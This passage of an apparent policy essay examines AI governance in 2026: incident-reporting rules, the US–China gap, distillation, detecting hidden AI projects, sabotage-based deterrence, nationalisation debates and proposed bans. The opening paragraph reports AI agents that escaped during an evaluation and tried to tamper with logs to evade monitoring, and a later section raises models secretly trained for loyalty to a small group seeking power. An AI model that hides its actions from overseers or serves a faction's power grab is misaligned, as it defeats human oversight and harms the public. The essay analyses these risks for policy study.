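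The definition of an incident can be hard to apply, as the Hugging Face attack shows. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The agents tried to tamper with logs, which looks like deception. OpenAI could argue that this happened during an evaluation, and California could reply that the evaluation was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

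The European rules look stronger because a company may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training a model. But they apply to models that companies place on the European market. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that it had not placed that model on the market. Some lawyers think the research exemption also covers the agents' escapes.

American securities law made Anthropic's threshold decision public, but it requires disclosure only from companies that sell securities to the public. They must report information that matters to investors, which may not include everything that matters to a defence ministry.

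### DeepSeek and the gap with China

The US government can at least question American companies, but it has to learn about Chinese companies from what they publish, what they buy and what spies can find out.

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which worked through problems at length before answering and came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

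DeepSeek had publicly released a preview of R1 in November 2024, and its report on V3 described the training method in detail. Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan later told Ezra Klein that the White House had been watching the company since about November 2023. So some officials had heard of DeepSeek more than a year before most politicians understood that it mattered.

The reaction also rested partly on a misunderstanding. The $5.6 million that newspapers reported as V3's cost covered only the final training run, calculated at chip rental prices. It left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips. Officials had overlooked a capable competitor and then heard exaggerated accounts of how little it had spent.

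Since then the American government has tested Chinese models more systematically. Its estimates in 2026 put the best ones about six to eight months behind the best American models. Evaluators usually measure such a gap by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. The result depends on the choice of tests, and a company that trains its model for popular tests can make the gap look smaller than it is.

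Such comparisons also cover only models that the testers can use. Anthropic's unreleased models would make the real American lead longer, unless Chinese companies were holding back equally good ones. A lead of the same length also matters more if progress is faster, since at twice the old pace, eight months would contain as much progress as 16 months did before.

### Copying by distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer does not need to steal the stronger model's weights. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers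 to use it to build competing models.

American companies had seen it first, because the questions are sent to their computers. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

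When a rival distills American models, the questions it sends them can give early warning of what it is building, because they show which skills it wants to copy. The warning reaches an American company rather than an intelligence agency, and it stops if the rival gets better at disguising its accounts or no longer needs American models.

Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies would struggle to overtake the models they copy, and officials could rely more on the measured gap. If not, a Chinese project could move ahead without first showing up in American companies' records.

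### Signs of a hidden project

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 115,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs rows of cooling machines outside or on the roof. Epoch AI counts these machines in satellite photographs to estimate how much power a site can use, and checks the result against building permits. An intelligence agency with better cameras could count the same machines in countries that do not publish permits, and could look for new power lines and substations.

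A much smaller project can still matter. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek V3 would use about three megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory. A government could also hide a larger project inside an existing commercial data centre, because the building looks the same from above whether its chips are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Chip purchases reveal more about some countries than others. American officials can ask Nvidia what it sold and to whom, but smuggling and domestic production make China's total supply uncertain. Even a perfect count of chips would show only how much computing power a country has, not what its researchers have learned to do with it.

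If faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic that METR describes, an analyst who spent the year counting the company's data centres would have missed it. American analysts made a similar error in the 1940s, when they relied on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply and were surprised by the first Soviet atomic test.

Flerov's method of looking for missing papers would also work poorly today, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons. A company that stops publishing may just be protecting its business.

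### Would a rival know when to attack?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had led the national commission on AI, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting that rival gain complete dominance. It would start with covert cyberattacks on training and, if those failed, might bomb data centres. Each power would expect this and hold back. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

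The strategy works only if a rival learns of the attempt in time to stop it. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states would find this much harder than the strategy assumes. Data centres and chips are poor measures of progress, as DeepSeek had shown, so a state might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on spies as well as satellites, and spies can get into AI companies. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand files about its AI chips and software while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. If one engineer could take that much, a determined intelligence service could probably find out that a company had an important new model.

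A government would have more trouble judging how important a development was. METR had the company's permission, 11 weeks and regular help from the two employees it thought knew most about the subject. Its estimate of the speed-up still had a wide range, and its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. A government relying on stolen documents would presumably know less.

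One reply is that deterrence does not require precise knowledge, since a government may act on a strong suspicion. Anthropic also announced in November that it had met its threshold, so Beijing could learn this without spying. But a secret Chinese government project would make no such announcement, so the United States would have to detect it by other means.

Acting on suspicion also means sometimes attacking a target that poses no threat. The Allies kept sabotaging Germany's heavy water supply after Germany had decided against an industrial bomb programme. They were already at war with Germany, so the mistake did them little diplomatic harm. An American attack on a Chinese data centre that turned out to be serving ordinary customers could start a war between nuclear powers. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned of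 escalation in their 2025 reply to the strategy.

Sabotage might not delay a project for long. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they detect a cyberattack, they can usually go back to the last good copy. An attacker who corrupted the training undetected could do more damage, but would need to know the project almost as well as its own engineers did. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that take months to replace, but the researchers, their methods and any copies of the model kept elsewhere would survive.

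## Who would develop human-level AI or brain emulation first

The first human-level AI could come from a private company acting freely, a company under state supervision, a state project, or a rival that copies or steals the work. Companies built all the leading models of 2026, so who gets there first depends largely on how much control governments take before one of those companies succeeds.

### A company acting freely

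Companies already have the researchers, the computers and the money. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That was almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets every year.

President Trump has also promised not to hold the companies back, telling the United Nations in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the same speech he told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He was enthusiastic about the industry, but his use of the word "superintelligence" is poor evidence that he had noticed human-level AI in particular.

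A company may lose control over who uses its models once officials object. In early 2026, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would force it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. She said no, adding, "We control which models we deploy," according to SoylentNews. That June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at officials' request.

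A company could avoid government restriction for longer by using its best model only for its own research, since no federal rule requires it to report such a model. But it would earn nothing from the model directly, and investors might not pay for the next one. In 2008 Shulman imagined a secret emulation company supporting itself by selling music and computer games, though those sales would not pay for a modern AI data centre.

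### A company under state supervision

On the evidence of 2026, a company will most likely fund and do the research, while the government gets early access to new models and can delay their release.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with shareholdings, government contracts, subsidies and export controls rather than a seizure, and he thinks that by this standard it has already begun. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a five per cent stake. But a small stake without voting rights would be a weak form of control, because it would give the public some of the profit but no say over what the company builds.

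In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened a stronger use of the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make the company accept the government's contracts. *Fortune* described this as a sort of soft nationalisation, according to SoylentNews.

Supervision mostly covers releases, so a foreign spy might learn of a breakthrough inside a company before officials did.

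### The case for a state project

In a state project, the government would decide what to build and who could use it, even if company employees did most of the work. The best-known argument for one is "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner was a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's security. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars. He thought the government might deal with the companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, without having to own them.

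Aschenbrenner's first reason was theft. He thought that no private company could protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service that made stealing them a top priority. Protecting them would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres.

Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. American agencies are not allowed to spy on those companies, so Beijing could know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they wrote. They wanted the government to start building a secure data centre before it was clear that one would be needed, because nobody can add good security to a finished one.

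Most of their witnesses are anonymous, and they blacked out parts of their own text, so readers can't check the claim about *every* company. Theft does happen, as the conviction of the Google engineer Linwei Ding showed. But by their account, a large fraction of the researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, so vetting strict enough to exclude them would slow the work. The Manhattan Project faced the same problem. It needed foreign-born physicists such as Fermi, but one of them, Fuchs, spied for the Soviet Union.

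Aschenbrenner also wanted the government to control how the technology spread. The government would organise an alliance of democracies, keep advanced AI from hostile states and terrorists, and decide who could give orders to the most powerful systems. He thought it absurd to leave that last decision to a chief executive, since nobody would let one command a nuclear arsenal.

In practice, the government might run the project badly. Harris and Harris thought the Department of Energy was the most plausible owner, but most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that it could manage the daily work. They therefore recommended a partnership in which officials handled security and the chain of command while companies supplied the expertise. This is close to strict supervision of private companies, so even strong supporters of a national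 project would leave much of the work to those companies.

By May 2026 little of Aschenbrenner's political forecast had come true. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, democracies had not formed an alliance, and export controls had loosened. The June order against Anthropic, a few weeks later, moved the government towards his prediction, but officials took control of a release and left the research to the company.

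### Is AI more like a bomb or like electricity?

Electricity transformed the economy, and no army can build tanks or missiles without it, so Aschenbrenner's premises would also have justified a Manhattan Project for electricity. Yet governments mostly buy electricity from ordinary suppliers. They keep the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leave the underlying industry open. If AI is a general input of this kind, an army could rent the same model as a bank and combine it with secret data and weapons, and the state would not need to own the model.

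The comparison has two weaknesses. A rival that copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas one that steals electricity does not gain a power station. A model may also need very little extra work to become a weapon, as the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos showed.

But the same abilities made Mythos useful to the companies that repaired their software with it. A government could reasonably restrict who can buy a few dangerous abilities, instead of keeping the model from those companies as if it were only a weapon or letting anyone buy it as if it were only an industrial input. It can do that without building the model itself.

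### Concentrated power

A state project might also give too few people too much power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, concludes mainly for this reason that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it describes the question as very uncertain.

If several companies are developing AI, experts at one can expose misconduct at another, and each company has to sell good models to stay in business. A single project could keep its best models for itself. Its leaders might secretly train the models to be loyal to a small group, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. In the worst case, the group could use the models to seize power permanently.

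Aschenbrenner had already replied to this worry, arguing that the American army could seize power if it wanted to, but that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. Private companies have no institutions with that record. His argument is good for an army of people but weaker for a project meant to replace human work, because a leader who can rely on obedient software needs fewer generals to agree.

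Forethought also doubts that a single project would solve the problem of theft. Such a project would be harder to steal from, but foreign spies would make more effort to do so, and the government could protect several companies instead. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell a central project's models, but admits that officials could later withdraw any such safeguard.

Countries could also share control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favors this option, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and, again, concentrated power. Sharing control would reassure members that no single government could misuse the technology, but each additional member would add another place it could be stolen from.

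### The disputes of 2026

Some executives have raised the idea of state control. Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would be nationalised if they took office workers' jobs and refused to help the armed forces.

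Opponents of the AI companies reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and does not trust oligarchs with it. Adam Thierer opposes state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks every major technological revolution brings demands for it. The history of the atomic bomb does not support his position, but the history of encryption does, since officials demanded control of a technology that turned out to be mainly civilian.

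In November the argument turned to whether people would stay in charge. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity might eventually have to hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The next day Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* in The Straits Times.

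In the statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei said that turning government over to AI was a terrible idea, but that an AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug was not running the world. He also opposed letting any single decision-maker determine how independently AI should work, and said that governments, companies and individuals should decide different cases, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

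AI research is a hard case for this distinction. Writing code for the next model is a task, but whoever does it influences the abilities and goals of every later model. Amodei said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, and that "we may want limits", without saying where they should be. The Straits Times reported that Claude was by then writing more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code. If that continues, a company could nominally be the first to develop human-level AI while its employees understand less and less of how the model was built.

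### A rival that copies the work

A developer that copies others normally finishes second, but Harris and Harris describe how one could finish first. In their scenario, Chinese spies notice that an American company is close to superintelligence and steal what they need. They then quietly sabotage the company while Chinese developers complete the work. Some former NSA officers told them that theft and sabotage were the most likely outcome if nothing changed.

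The plan requires a good deal of luck, because the spies would have to steal the right things at the right time and the sabotage would have to go unnoticed for long enough. China would also need enough chips to finish, much as the Soviet Union still needed plutonium after it had the American bomb design.

A Chinese developer might also get there first without stealing anything. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made certain employees hand in their passports, and a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They read the investment as a possible first move towards a national superintelligence project. It could equally be a large industrial policy of the kind China has had since 2017.

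### The arithmetic of a lead

Who comes first matters more if the lead is large. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world, including whether to share power.

If research runs *s* times faster than before, a lead of calendar time *L* equals *s* × *L* of progress at the old pace. METR's estimate of *s* for Anthropic in 2026 is close to 2. If *s* were 10, a century of progress would happen in a decade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives as an example of what to expect once AI can do much of the work of human researchers.

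The table uses the four-year gap between the American and Soviet bombs and the six to eight months by which Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Calendar lead | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 4 years | 8 years | 40 years |
| Six to eight months | 6–8 months | 12–16 months | 60–80 months |
| Six to eight months, but the work leaks after three | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
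| Six to eight months, then the leader pauses for three | 3–5 months | 6–10 months | 30–50 months |

If progress is ten times faster than the ordinary pace, a lead of six to eight months is worth more than the four-year nuclear gap was. This is the strongest reason to think that a short lead in AI could matter as much as a long one in nuclear weapons.

The table assumes that both sides work equally fast, so the rival reaches the leader's present position in six to eight months whatever the value of *s*. If the rival kept to the old pace, it would need five years or more to make the 60 to 80 months of progress in the last column, and the leader would get further ahead in the meantime.

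If the rival steals the advances, it gets each one three months late, about as late as the Soviet Union got the design of the implosion bomb, and can use it immediately. A rival without enough chips would benefit less, because it couldn't also use a stolen model to speed up its own research as a rival with enough chips could.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead partly so that it could "spend some of our lead" on making AI safe, and his example is a three-month delay. That delay would use up about six per cent of a four-year lead, but half of a six-month lead. If the work leaked after three months, the delay would use up the whole lead. So a country that wants to be able to stop and check its systems has a good reason to prevent theft first.

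If both countries agreed to a limit on chips that halved their rate of progress, the gap in progress between them would stay the same, but the trailing country would need twice as long to close it. A lead of six to eight months would become one of 12 to 16. The leader might like such a deal, but the trailing country would be agreeing to stay behind for longer. If the trailing country keeps up mainly by copying, however, it would stay the same number of months behind, and the gap in progress would eventually halve.

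Forethought suggests directly limiting how far the leading company can get ahead, by requiring it to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would work no matter how fast research progressed, but each buyer would be another company from which spies could steal the weights.

This arithmetic does not apply neatly to armies or factories. A country with forty years' worth of new research would still have to build the weapons, and faster research does not shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

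### Bills to ban or pause the work

Congress could also try to stop everyone from developing advanced AI. On 25 March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for it.

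The ban on superintelligence would also cover human-level AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A brain emulation would match human performance by design, but a court would have to decide whether a copied brain counted as artificial intelligence.

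The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or use a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even inside a company. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw existing products. That is a serious objection to the drafting, but a ban on internal use would at least cover the unreleased models that the government's testing framework misses.

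Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. Reason reported that in November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with AI improving itself, and hoped that some Republicans might vote for it.

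The usual objection to an American pause is that China would carry on. If China worked as fast as the United States and did not depend on copying American models, the United States could use a lead of six to eight months to pause for that long before China caught up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

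Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Harris and Harris reported in 2025 that none of the national security professionals they had spoken to took cooperation with China seriously. They thought a deal would need chips that inspectors could monitor and switch off remotely, and that such chips were years away.

### Could emulation still come first?

Emulation is behind in money and people, and it would be no easier to keep secret.

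| | Human-level AI | Human brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | About $300 billion of infrastructure spending in 2025, mostly for AI | About $100 billion for the first brain map, by Schons's estimate, with no one yet offering to pay |
| Talent | Large teams at several companies | Fewer than 500 people working on it directly |
| Secrecy | A visible data centre, but hidden research results | A visible scanning plant, but a finished model that fits in a van |

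AI and brain emulation differ most in how their development is funded. An AI company can sell each model and use the revenue to help train the next. A brain model, as Hanson pointed out in 2011, does not work at all until it is right, so an emulation project needs other funding for decades. Funders of medical research can pay for maps of mouse brains, but they have less obvious reason to pay for a running copy of a person.

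Emulation could still come first if AI research stopped for a long time. If Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is right, a ban on AI would have to last about twenty years, exempt emulation, and allow emulation researchers enough computing power.

Faster AI would also help brain emulation, but mostly after human-level AI had already been developed. If research went ten times faster, twenty years of work on scanning and interpretation would take two. The scanning itself would speed up less, because microscopes would still have to photograph every slice of the brain.
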